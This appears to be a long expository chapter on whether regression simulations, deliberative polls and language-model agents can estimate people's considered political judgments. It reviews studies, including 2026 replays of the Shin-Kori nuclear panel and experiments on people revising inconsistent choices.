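Informed people may have learned their own side's positions as well as facts. The political scientist John Zaller argues that public opinion mostly follows cues from political leaders, and that the best-informed people are the best at picking up cues from their own side. If so, simulating higher quiz scores for everyone might show what people would think if they followed their side's leaders more closely. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Zaller's informed citizens reject messages that conflict with their values, so they are using leaders as specialists who share their outlook. That may be a sensible way for Ruth to form an opinion about a road charge. But it means the simulation partly predicts what her party's leaders are recommending this year, and her reflective verdict need not depend on that.

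An experiment can test whether knowledge changes opinion by giving information to people chosen at random. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) did this with an environmental law. The information clearly increased people's knowledge of the law but had no effect on their attitudes or behaviour. Among people who received no information, those who already knew more about the law did not differ in their attitudes from those who knew less, so comparing the two groups would have given the right answer. This is encouraging, but both estimates were zero, so we still don't know whether such a comparison can be trusted when it shows a large difference, as it often does in Althaus's data.

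### Which traits to hold fixed

The simulation is supposed to show what Ruth would think if she knew more but were otherwise the same person. If the model held no traits fixed, it would give everyone the same average information effect, and we would learn little about Ruth in particular. If it held all her attitudes fixed, learning could never change her mind. Ahlstrom-Vij holds fixed background traits and a few that reflect broad values, such as party and religion, but not authoritarian attitudes. He argues that people may be born with a tendency towards authoritarianism, but that what they learn early in life can affect whether it develops. Holding authoritarian attitudes fixed would rule out that effect in advance.

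He also ran the regression both ways.

| Regression | Remain if fully informed | Shift from 49.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Without party and union membership | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| Main version | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| With authoritarian attitudes held fixed | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

Ahlstrom-Vij stresses that all three versions move towards Remain, and suggests that a real system could average several reasonable models. The direction of the shift looks fairly stable, but its size is much less so, since holding one more trait fixed halves it. Adding the smallest shift to the actual referendum result gives Remain 50.6%, so holding another trait of that kind fixed could have put Leave ahead. Averaging wouldn't correct any errors that come from the quiz or the comparison between people, because all three versions use the same ones.

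More data can't fully settle which version is right, because the disagreement is partly about what makes someone the same person after learning more. Althaus and Ahlstrom-Vij both hold education fixed, for example, so their simulations include people who left school early but know as much about politics as the top scorers. Such people exist, but they may be unusual in other ways, and the models use them to predict what everyone else who left school early would think if they knew as much.

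The philosopher David Estlund raised a more general worry that some unmeasured trait might be correlated with education and distort the result. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name the trait, researchers can build a better model. If they can't, he argues, they are demanding a certainty that no electoral system could provide, because low turnout or the drawing of district boundaries might distort any election.

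The reply works against someone who would reject the model merely because it might be wrong. But a critic who doesn't demand certainty can still reasonably ask how large the error might be, and the authoritarianism result already suggests that leaving out one trait can shift the estimate by 2 or 3 points. Ordinary elections also have a check that modelled ones lack, because someone can recount the ballots if officials miscount them. Researchers could recheck the interviews and arithmetic behind a modelled election, but they couldn't compare the result with actual informed votes, because nobody cast any.

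### What the quiz measures

In the British example, being fully informed means answering four questions correctly. The survey had six, but Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two because they were so easy that they didn't separate people who knew more from people who knew less. He doesn't claim that someone who is fully informed in this sense is an ideal citizen. He defends short quizzes by arguing that someone who can name several foreign leaders probably knows a great deal else about politics. He cites research by Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who found that scores on as few as five questions tracked interviewers' ratings of how informed people were, and that people who know one area of politics tend to know others.

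A short quiz may therefore rank people well without capturing the facts that would change their minds about a particular policy. Ruth could name every minister in the government and still not know that the road charge exempts night shifts. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used surveys and randomized experiments to study specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the American federal budget goes to foreign aid. These facts significantly influenced people's political judgments, and measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture that influence.

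Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005), in *Attitudes to biotechnology*, ran the simulation with two measures, one of general scientific knowledge and one of knowledge of modern genetics. Knowledge seemed to matter for attitudes to genetic science, but how it mattered depended on the use of the technology and on the person's social position. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* makes a related observation about politics. A person's general knowledge is the same whichever question they answer, so if information effects differ in size and direction between questions, something besides knowledge must be contributing.

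The top score also falls far short of the ideal behind it. Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". For Mansbridge, perfect information includes what people would know after living out the consequences of every option. This standard is close to a reflective verdict, and it has the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati found in ideal advisors. The simulation can only raise people's knowledge to that of the survey's best-informed respondents, none of whom had lived through both Leave and Remain.

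### Two estimates from the same people

A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they learn about an issue, which avoids comparing different people. *Considered Opinions*, a study of deliberative polling in Britain, reports that the first one took place in Manchester in 1994 with 301 participants. Over a few days, participants meet in small groups led by trained moderators and prepare questions for competing experts and political leaders. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, the changes in participants' answers are supposed to represent what the public would conclude with more opportunity to become informed and engaged.

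Such a poll measures considered judgments, so it can test a regression's predictions, just as it could test those of other models, including the language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). Researchers have rarely used one to test the regressions directly. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, did so by applying both deliberative polling and the regression method of Bartels, Delli Carpini, Keeter and Althaus to the same sample. If the two methods had used different samples, their estimates might have disagreed only because the samples differed.

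Sturgis compared the two methods across a range of prominent policy areas. With both, political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences, but much of this effect cancelled out across the public. Collective opinion shifted modestly on most issues and substantially on "a significant minority of issues". Sturgis found the two sets of estimates broadly similar and took this as some support for both methods.

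"Some" seems about right, because two methods can agree without either being very good when collective opinion hardly moves. Suppose a deliberative poll covers 20 issues, and opinion shifts by 2 points on 15 of them and by 12 points on the other 5. Someone who predicted no change at all would be within 2 points on 15 of the 20 issues. A regression would have to do better than that to be worth using, and it could only do much better on the 5 issues with large shifts. The minority of issues with large shifts in Sturgis's data are therefore the most informative for the comparison. If both methods showed similar shifts in the same direction on those issues, their agreement would be hard to explain as luck.

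Totals also don't show how a person's opinions fit together. Sturgis (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, noted that research on deliberative polls had concentrated on answers to individual questions and paid little attention to whether each person's attitudes were consistent with one another. Reflective judgments should presumably be consistent, but two methods could agree on every total even if individuals' opinions were inconsistent.

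### Whether a weekend makes people informed

Althaus doubts that a deliberative poll is the right standard. He holds, as does Ahlstrom-Vij, that being informed takes more than a couple of days' exposure to good information. Informed people have well-developed ways of thinking about politics and a lot of background knowledge, and both affect how they interpret new information. Ruth might understand every word of an economist's explanation of the road charge on Saturday, but someone who has followed city budgets for twenty years would notice that the revenue estimate was optimistic.

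This is a fair objection to treating the participants' final answers as fully informed, but it creates two problems for the regression. If long experience and habits of thought are what change opinions, then the quiz score mostly indicates who has them. The simulation would be predicting what Ruth would think after years of becoming a different sort of citizen, though it is meant to change only her knowledge. The objection also weakens the best available test. Suppose the regression predicts 54% support for the charge and a deliberative poll finds 47%. A supporter of the regression can say that the weekend was too short, and a critic can say that the regression compared the wrong people. The two results alone can't show who is right. A longer programme, such as paying randomly chosen residents to study city politics for a year, might help, but by the end they would no longer be typical residents.

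Agreement between the two methods is more useful, because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. In a regression, a difference in temperament can look like an effect of knowledge, while in a deliberative poll, the influence of a persuasive speaker or a dominant group member can look like learning. These errors would produce the same shift only by coincidence, so when the methods agree, we have more reason to trust both as estimates of what people would think with somewhat more knowledge than they have now.

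However, neither method gives the reflective verdict, and both could be wrong about it in the same way. The regression is limited to what the best-informed respondents already know, and the poll to what the organizers and experts can tell people. If everyone in the city, including the economists, is wrong about how traffic will change over the next ten years, the mistake will affect both estimates. Moral mistakes that informed people share would also affect both. A regression on Americans in 1800 would have estimated what people would want if they knew as much as the best-informed Americans of the time, and a weekend of discussion would have drawn its experts from those same people.

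## Language models replaying a real deliberative poll

A regression can only work from opinions that some survey respondents already hold. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text, might do more, because researchers can instruct copies of it to answer as particular people, give them a briefing and have them argue with one another. If the copies reached the same opinions as real participants, a city could learn the result of a deliberative poll without holding one. Several teams tested this idea in 2026 by replaying discussions that real people had held.

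### Rebuilding the Shin-Kori panel

In 2017 a panel of 471 South Koreans considered whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed them before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion. The organizers later released individual records from the first survey.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Chaemin Jang and colleagues used 498 of those records to build simulated participants, or agents. Each agent was a language model given a one-line description of a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The 498 respondents matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age, but the description left out their opinion of the reactors, which the model had to predict.

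Each agent first chose privately between resuming and halting construction. It then received a short summary of each side's case and chose again. The agents then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In each round, every agent received the transcript so far and added a few sentences. After each round, it answered the private question again. Jang and colleagues ran the whole procedure with six models. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

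| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. The simulations' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was within sampling error of the panel's first answers. The average of the six initial figures was 54.8%, close to the panel's 57.0%, because the errors mostly cancelled. By the end, every model underestimated support, and the average was 41.5%, almost 18 points too low. Testing the average only on the first survey would therefore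 have made it seem much more reliable than it was.

The middle column can mislead in a similar way. After the summaries, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were both within sampling error of the panel, but their support for resuming had fallen while the panel's had risen slightly.

Simply predicting that the first survey's result would stand would have been 2 points off at the end, while the most accurate simulation was 10 points off. The panel's three days may still have achieved something, because the share of the panel who were undecided fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% at the last, even though the balance between the two sides hardly moved. When the agents could also choose "undecided", between 11% and 67% of them did so at the start, depending on the model.

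The agents were better at predicting which groups were more supportive than at predicting how supportive each group was. Where two groups of real respondents, such as men and women, differed by more than 5 points in the first survey, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their estimates of support within each group were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

### What changed the agents' answers

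In a separate part of the study, agents debated Korean climate and birth-rate policy, and the debates looked like deliberation. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and they gave reasons and responded to one another more as the rounds went on. Jang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what caused the changes.

In the sealed monologue, each agent received only its own earlier turns, not those of the other five. If discussion was changing the agents' answers, removing it should have changed the result. On the reactors, the final figures differed from those of the debates by at most 9 points, and no model matched the panel in either version. On the policy questions, five of the six models ended with nearly the same split with or without discussion. Other agents' turns affected individual groups a little, but most of the change in answers happened without them.

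To test whether answers change just because a question is repeated, the researchers asked the policy questions again with no speaking in between. About 16% of the main model's answers changed, and between 5% and 30% across the models, but the groups stayed close to the even split they had started with. Repetition can therefore account for some individual changes, but not for whole groups moving to one side. Groups moved that way when the agents produced arguments, even if no other agent received them, but the study doesn't establish why.

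Another control added a line to each agent's first speaking turn stating which side its real respondent had taken in the first survey. Agents built from undecided respondents got no line. Final support for resuming rose to between 43% and 54%, with a majority in five of the six models, and two models came within sampling error of the panel. But the agents were mostly copying the line. When it contradicted an agent's own answer after the summaries, the agent ended on the stated side in 88% to 100% of cases. Copying the first-survey answers directly would have given 57.0%, which is closer to the panel than any of the six results. In the policy debates, a similar line reduced the share of the main model's agents changing sides from about half to almost none. How often agents change their minds is therefore poor evidence of how often people would, because one line of instructions can almost stop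 them from doing so.

The researchers also gave agents a single argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. This may partly explain why debates and monologues ended so similarly. Nobody ran the test on the real panel, so we don't know how much its members discounted one another's arguments.

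Reading the transcripts would not have exposed these problems. Two other language models scored the policy debates and the sealed monologues on how well agents justified their views, how much they appealed to the common good and how respectful they were. The monologues scored at least as high as the debates on all three.

### Knowing the result and predicting it

When the researchers asked directly, without assigning a persona, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. Although this answer was in their training data, the same models then simulated panels that wanted to halt construction.

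If a simulation had ended at 59%, the researchers could not have told from that figure alone whether the model had predicted how Koreans deliberate or repeated what it learned from news reports. In any test that uses a past event, a successful replay is good evidence of prediction only if the model could not have recalled the result.

Jang and colleagues therefore reran the simulation with a fictional plant, "Garam units 1 and 2", and removed the date and the nearby place names. If knowledge of the real case had distorted the models' answers, this should have brought them closer to the panel's. No model came more than 2 points closer, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final figure fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, and Claude-Haiku-5.5's from 36.9% to 20.3%. Perhaps recognizing the real case had kept these models closer to the panel's answers, or perhaps the place names had given them useful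 information about the region. The disguise was also incomplete, because the summaries still mentioned a well-known Korean earthquake and the project's actual costs. A cleaner test would be to record a model's predictions before a new poll.

The study has other limits. The real session had expert presentations, moderators and time for questions, while each agent took three short turns. The summaries were only about 340 Korean characters each, so their wording may have pushed the agents towards halting. Five personal attributes are also very little information about a person. Because the organizers didn't release individual records from the later surveys, the researchers could compare only totals, not how individuals' views changed. A richer simulation might do better, particularly since the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

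The poll can't rule out that a simulated 44% is closer to Koreans' reflective verdict than the panel's 59%. But most of the models were also wrong about the views panelists stated before they received any information or discussed the issue, which should have been much easier to predict. So we have little reason to trust the models' predictions of a verdict that no one can observe.

### An American poll with a different pattern of errors

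Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, replayed another deliberative poll, America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. They gave five models a balanced briefing and compared the changes in the models' answers with the changes in the real participants' answers. The clearest differences were on five questions about supporters of the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants became 0.21 points less hostile, while GPT-5.1's agents became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the participants, and DeepSeek V3 barely changed.

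The comparison is somewhat unfair because the voters also spent time in discussion and with experts, while the agents only received the briefing. In a control where articles about pasta, gardening and chess replaced the briefing, agents built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both became 0.75 points less hostile. This is more than three times the change in the real voters, and more than half of the 1.36-point change that Gemini showed after the political briefing. Much of the agents' apparent response to balanced information may therefore have been a response to having any text before the question, a problem that more discussion wouldn't fix.

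Since the models failed in different ways, no standard correction would work for all of them. Wali and Tayyab recommend that anyone who wants to simulate opinion change first hold a small deliberative poll on the subject, then use the results to find out how their model goes wrong.

### Replaying groups on a reasoning task

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used discussions of the Wason task, which has a correct answer. People see four cards with letters or numbers on them and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed the task online and gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. Otherwise, the agents would have started with far more correct answers than the humans did.

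The result to be predicted was how often everyone in a group ended with the same answer. Even for the human groups, this rate depended on how Shao counted the roughly one-fifth of people who stayed silent.

| Whose answers count | Groups | Human groups in full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, using the last recorded choice | 100 | 24.0% |
| Those who submitted an answer | 98 | 52.0% |
| Those who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
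| Everyone's, in groups where all posted | 45 | 51.1% |

The agents almost always spoke, so the fairest comparison is probably with the 45 groups in which every person spoke. For those groups, agents using a DeepSeek model fully agreed 85.2% of the time in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% of the time in its step-by-step reasoning mode. They overstated human consensus by 34 and 44 points, and the comparison based on submitted answers gave almost the same gaps. Measured against the 24.0% figure, the errors would have been 62 and 72 points. The size of the error can therefore depend on what researchers count as a person's answer.

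Because the Wason task is famous, Shao also checked whether the agents were recalling the answer. When neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" replaced the letters and numbers, the reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups. But the share of groups agreeing on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%, so agreement among these agents did not indicate that they were right.

When the other agents' messages were hidden, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents had been influencing one another. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. Unlike five strangers, these copies of one model mostly reached the same answer when reasoning separately.

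### Whether the problem is general

One nuclear decision and one card puzzle might be unusual cases. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) collected discussions on 107 topics among 2,832 Americans in 708 groups of four. Each participant privately rated a statement, talked online with the other three members in turn and then rated it again. The researchers built a digital twin of each participant, a language model given data about that person, including their initial opinion and their reasons for it. On seven topics with a known scientific answer, such as whether the planets' positions at birth affect personality, the twins' opinions moved much closer together, while the spread of opinion in the human groups hardly changed.

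In the same work, training a small model on messages that people had written brought the amount of convergence much closer to the human level, even on topics it had not been trained on. In fully simulated conversations, the average gap between the opinions in simulated and real messages fell from 1.68 to 1.36 on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5, which is still more than one step on that scale.

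Other studies suggest that too much agreement is common but not universal. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) replayed an experiment in which 341 people saw others' ratings of a political statement and could revise their own. Of the 12 models tested, 11 followed the other ratings more closely than people had when revising. But *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that simulated groups start with about a third of the diversity of human groups and then stay as they are or drift slightly apart, while human groups converge.

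These findings are probably compatible, because agents given real people's differing opinions have plenty of room to converge, while agents that generate their own start out too similar to converge much further. Agents can also reach the same result as people by a different process. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on reasoning tasks, discussion helped the average member more often than the best one, among both people and agents. But the agents followed majorities more, brought up less of the information that only one member had, and settled earlier. A simulation that matches people on one question for different reasons may not match them on the next.

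### Where simulated groups did better

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They replayed three foreign-policy experiments in which people received different versions of a scenario. In one, the options for responding to an epidemic were described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The human data covered 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which a leader decided after hearing from advisers. Simulated groups, built on the older model GPT-4o, responded to the change of version in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. They matched in four under a stricter standard that also considered statistical significance.

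The difference between two versions of a scenario is easier to predict than the Shin-Kori result, and often useful. Suppose agents understate support for a risky policy by 15 points under both versions. The predicted difference is still correct because the error cancels. The error doesn't cancel in a prediction of a single figure, such as that 59% of a panel will favour resuming construction. A city planning a deliberative poll could use simulations to choose which of ten briefing formats to try on people, even if it couldn't trust the simulations to predict the final vote.

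With only six comparisons, random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses is also one of the best-known findings in psychology, so the model's training data may have included it. The simulated members disagreed with one another too little on two of the three tasks. The study also did not show that the agents could identify who would be most affected. For individuals, the human and simulated results agreed in 91 of 108 checks on whether a personal trait changed the effect, but in all 91 neither showed a clear relationship.

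In the experiments on individuals, Zhu and colleagues also combined simulated answers with the real answers of a quarter of the participants. Adding the simulated answers barely reduced the average error in the estimated effects, from 0.086 with the same real answers alone to about 0.085. The researchers recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run on human groups, and their results support this use fairly well.

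*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports another positive result, for one step of a discussion. The data came from small British groups whose members wrote opinions on a political question, received a joint statement drafted by an AI mediator, and wrote criticisms that the mediator used to revise it. The researchers trained models on these criticisms, then had the models write criticisms on behalf of new participants. Even when models replaced the whole group at this step, the participants' estimated agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all.

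But the models worked from opinions the participants had written, and another model estimated the agreement. No participant rated the new statements. The test therefore compared one prediction with another, and Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation.

### The answers behind the tests

Most of these tests were possible because someone had asked real people the same question before and after a discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) likewise uses past deliberative polls to judge how conversations with chatbots change opinions. The data also determined what each test could detect. Jang and colleagues could check each stage of the Shin-Kori poll because the organizers had surveyed the panel each time, but could not follow individuals because the later records were unavailable.

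Suppose a government facing a similar decision today relied on the same six models instead of convening a panel. It would have thousands of pages of respectful, well-argued discussion and a majority for halting construction from each model. That agreement might well make it confident, but it would have no panel vote to check the models against, like the real panel's 59.2% majority against halting.

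## Experiments in which people reconsider their own choices

A panel's vote is a good standard for a model only if the panelists would stand by their answers. If they would have voted differently a week later, a model that missed the vote by ten points may have missed only a temporary opinion. Economists and psychologists have studied, on a small scale, whether people stand by their answers, by showing them their own choices and letting them reconsider, or by asking them the same question several times. Some of the most careful experiments use gambles, because a researcher can point out that two choices between gambles conflict without saying which one is better.

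### Rules people endorse and then break

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" in reversing a preference. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether other people also see their own inconsistent choices as errors.

The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first considered six standard rules of consistent choice. For each rule, they could have it applied to a later choice, with real money at stake, or make that choice themselves. Between 82% and 90% accepted each rule. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". On average, only 11% accepted these, so most participants weren't just agreeing to everything.

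Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Participants broke a rule 30% of the time if they had endorsed it and 24% of the time if they had not, which is not a significant difference. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

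| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Make the same choice each time it comes up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore a part that two gambles share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
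| If you prefer A to B, prefer a coin flip between A and C to one between B and C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Pick the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, participants did both or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

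When their choices conflicted with the standard rules, participants changed their choices far more often than they dropped the rule. With the opposites of those rules, they dropped the rule more often. This is good evidence that people regard some of their own choices as mistakes. But how often participants changed their choices varied widely from rule to rule. The last of the six rules was the most popular, yet participants changed their choices to fit it in only 29% of conflicts.

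Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. Participants revised their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases, the first two in the table. Some of the other comparisons had little chance of showing a difference. The opposite of the third rule, for example, produced only seven conflicts. Bayle and colleagues then tested the first rule on 451 Americans online. On average, participants who had endorsed and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. The effect is real but much smaller than in the laboratory.

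People who leave a conflict unresolved may have understood the rule and rejected it, or they may not have seen how it applied. Bayle and colleagues suspect that the last three rules are harder to apply because they involve combining gambles. The difference matters for predicting a reflective verdict because someone who has rejected a rule may already have reached their verdict, while someone who is confused might change their mind after a better explanation.

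Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people suggests that not everyone who breaks the coin-flip rule is merely confused. Participants also attempted puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average puzzle scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but a developer who built the rule into a model of ideal reasoning would be assuming a rule that the participants who reasoned better on the puzzles often rejected.

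### Retirement gambles

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, wanted to get closer to what people would choose after full deliberation and without reasoning errors, an ideal for which they cite Railton among others. They worry that a rule can seem more attractive than it should when nobody presents the case against it. They describe a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants arguments for and against a rule much like the coin-flip rule, and participants found the argument against it more compelling.

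Benjamin and colleagues showed people the same choice in different forms instead of stating a rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. One form presented a gamble in two stages, and another gave only the final odds. About a quarter of the answers to these two forms conflicted. The researchers later showed students their two answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could change either answer, switch both or leave them as they were.

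About half of these screens showed answers that already agreed, to test whether students would revise their answers just because they were invited to. The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

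One kind of inconsistency stayed at about 14%. Some students chose differently at a later stage depending on whether they had themselves turned down a safe investment to get there. They may think that what they gave up is relevant.

The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in answers was random error. The variance of this error fell by about 70% over the two sessions, with no clear change in average risk aversion. Reflection mainly made these students' answers less erratic. A model that predicted only their average attitude to risk might therefore seem equally accurate whether it was tested against their first or last answers.

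In 46% of their explanations for revising a choice, students said the first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for consistency. The second is more ambiguous because the procedure may have created a preference instead of uncovering one. The wording on the screens may also have hinted at the expected answer, since it described students as having chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. The researchers recommend using "and" in future, and suggest letting people change a revised choice back to the original.

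### The same kidney question ten times

For most moral questions, researchers have no such rule to point to. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead asked people the same questions repeatedly. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, based on facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how many dependents each had. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six cases, rearranging the patients and facts to make the repeats harder to recognize.

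In the easy cases of the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time across the two studies. The second study asked participants to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so few of these departures were slips that they noticed. People also changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult.

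Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these figures may suggest. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance that two of their answers differ is

2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24%.

A model that knew everyone's usual answer to these cases perfectly would still match only 86% of answers if each person were asked once, and the other 14% would look like the model's error. Asking each person three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the disagreement to about 5%. Totals are less affected because switches in opposite directions partly cancel. If 60% of people usually choose patient A and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a single survey will find about 57% for A on average, because more people switch away from A than towards it.

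Training on single answers has a similar problem. Boerstler and colleagues fitted statistical models to participants' answers from different sessions and found that the models' predictions differed significantly. A model trained on Ruth's answers from Monday might therefore make different predictions from one trained on her answers from Thursday, even if nothing relevant happened in between.

Some of this variation may reflect close decisions rather than error. A person who finds two patients almost equally deserving may reasonably choose either, and a prediction of "60% likely to choose A" describes that person's view better than a firm yes or no. Participants also had no briefing or discussion, so their answers were stated views rather than considered judgments, which may be steadier. The retirement experiment suggests that reflection can reduce random variation, but we can't infer from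 it how large the reduction would be for choices about kidneys.

A larger kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), had 1,227 participants after attention checks and repeated six cases across sessions and twice within each session. This design helps distinguish inconsistency from a lasting change of mind. Different answers to the same case within an hour are more likely to be noise, while someone who consistently chooses A in the early sessions and B in the later ones has probably changed their view.

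### Changes people do not notice

Instead of surveying people repeatedly, researchers could ask them whether they changed their minds, or whether they would, which may be much easier. *Awareness of opinion change* (Himmelroos and Christensen, 2024) compares people's reports of whether they changed their minds with the actual changes in their answers. It uses data from two Finnish mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens who meet to discuss an issue. One had 135 participants and discussed nuclear power in 2006, and the other had 207 and discussed immigration in 2012. Participants answered the same policy questions before and after the discussion, and afterwards also said whether their position had changed.

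People who switched sides on more questions were slightly more likely to report a change. The correlation was 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration, though an alternative calculation gave about zero for nuclear power. People who had moved further towards the extreme they already favoured were less likely to report a change, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.20 respectively.

Poor self-awareness may not explain all of this result. Someone who moves from mild to strong support for nuclear power could fairly say that their position hasn't changed. And if answers vary at random, as they did in the kidney studies, some measured changes aren't changes of mind, so even perfectly self-aware people wouldn't report them. But correlations this low still make self-reports a poor measure of opinion change.

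Suppose the city asks Ruth whether a weekend of study would change her mind about the road charge. The Finnish study tested people's awareness of past changes, not their forecasts, so it doesn't directly show that her answer would be wrong. But someone who can't reliably report a change of opinion that has just happened probably can't predict one that depends on arguments they haven't heard. The city has to ask her the policy question before and after the weekend to find out whether it changes her opinion.

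Even that comparison needs a control group. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed three online deliberative polls, two of which also surveyed people who received no briefing or discussion. Instead of looking only at averages, they took every pair of participants and compared who was more in favour of a proposal before and after. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

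It equals 1 if everyone keeps the same rank, even if the whole group becomes more favourable. The researchers broke ties at random, in the same way before and after.

| Poll | People who deliberated | τ after deliberation | τ in the control group | Pairs reversed: deliberation | Pairs reversed: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, on the metaverse | 6,342 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38% | 35% |
| 2023, on generative AI | 1,529 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34% | 31% |

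The values of τ are medians across the questions, and the shares of reversed pairs are calculated from them as (1 − τ)/2. Deliberation increased the reordering very consistently, on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. But it added only about 3 percentage points to the share of reversed pairs, which was roughly a third even without deliberation, so most of the reordering among participants was not due to deliberation.

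Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reordering reflects people reconsidering their views, since conformity alone would tend to preserve the order. That's plausible, but people would also change places if they had become less certain and answered more erratically. Another survey a month later would help distinguish these explanations, because real changes of mind should last longer than erratic answers.

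### Whether further reflection would change the answer

All of these experiments observe judgments that people actually reach. To learn about D − R, the gap between considered judgments and reflective verdicts, we need evidence about how those judgments would change with further reflection. If they stop changing as people reflect for longer, that would be one sign that they are approaching a fixed point, an answer that further reflection would not change. Another sign would be that people reach the same answer when they hear the arguments in different orders.

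A plateau in revisions is limited evidence that people's views have settled, partly because people get tired. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where keeping a choice for oneself cost a dollar, participants endorsed more rules and so faced more conflicts, and they left 33% unresolved at first and 65% at the end. If the researchers had measured only how often people revised, they might have mistaken giving up for settling on a view.

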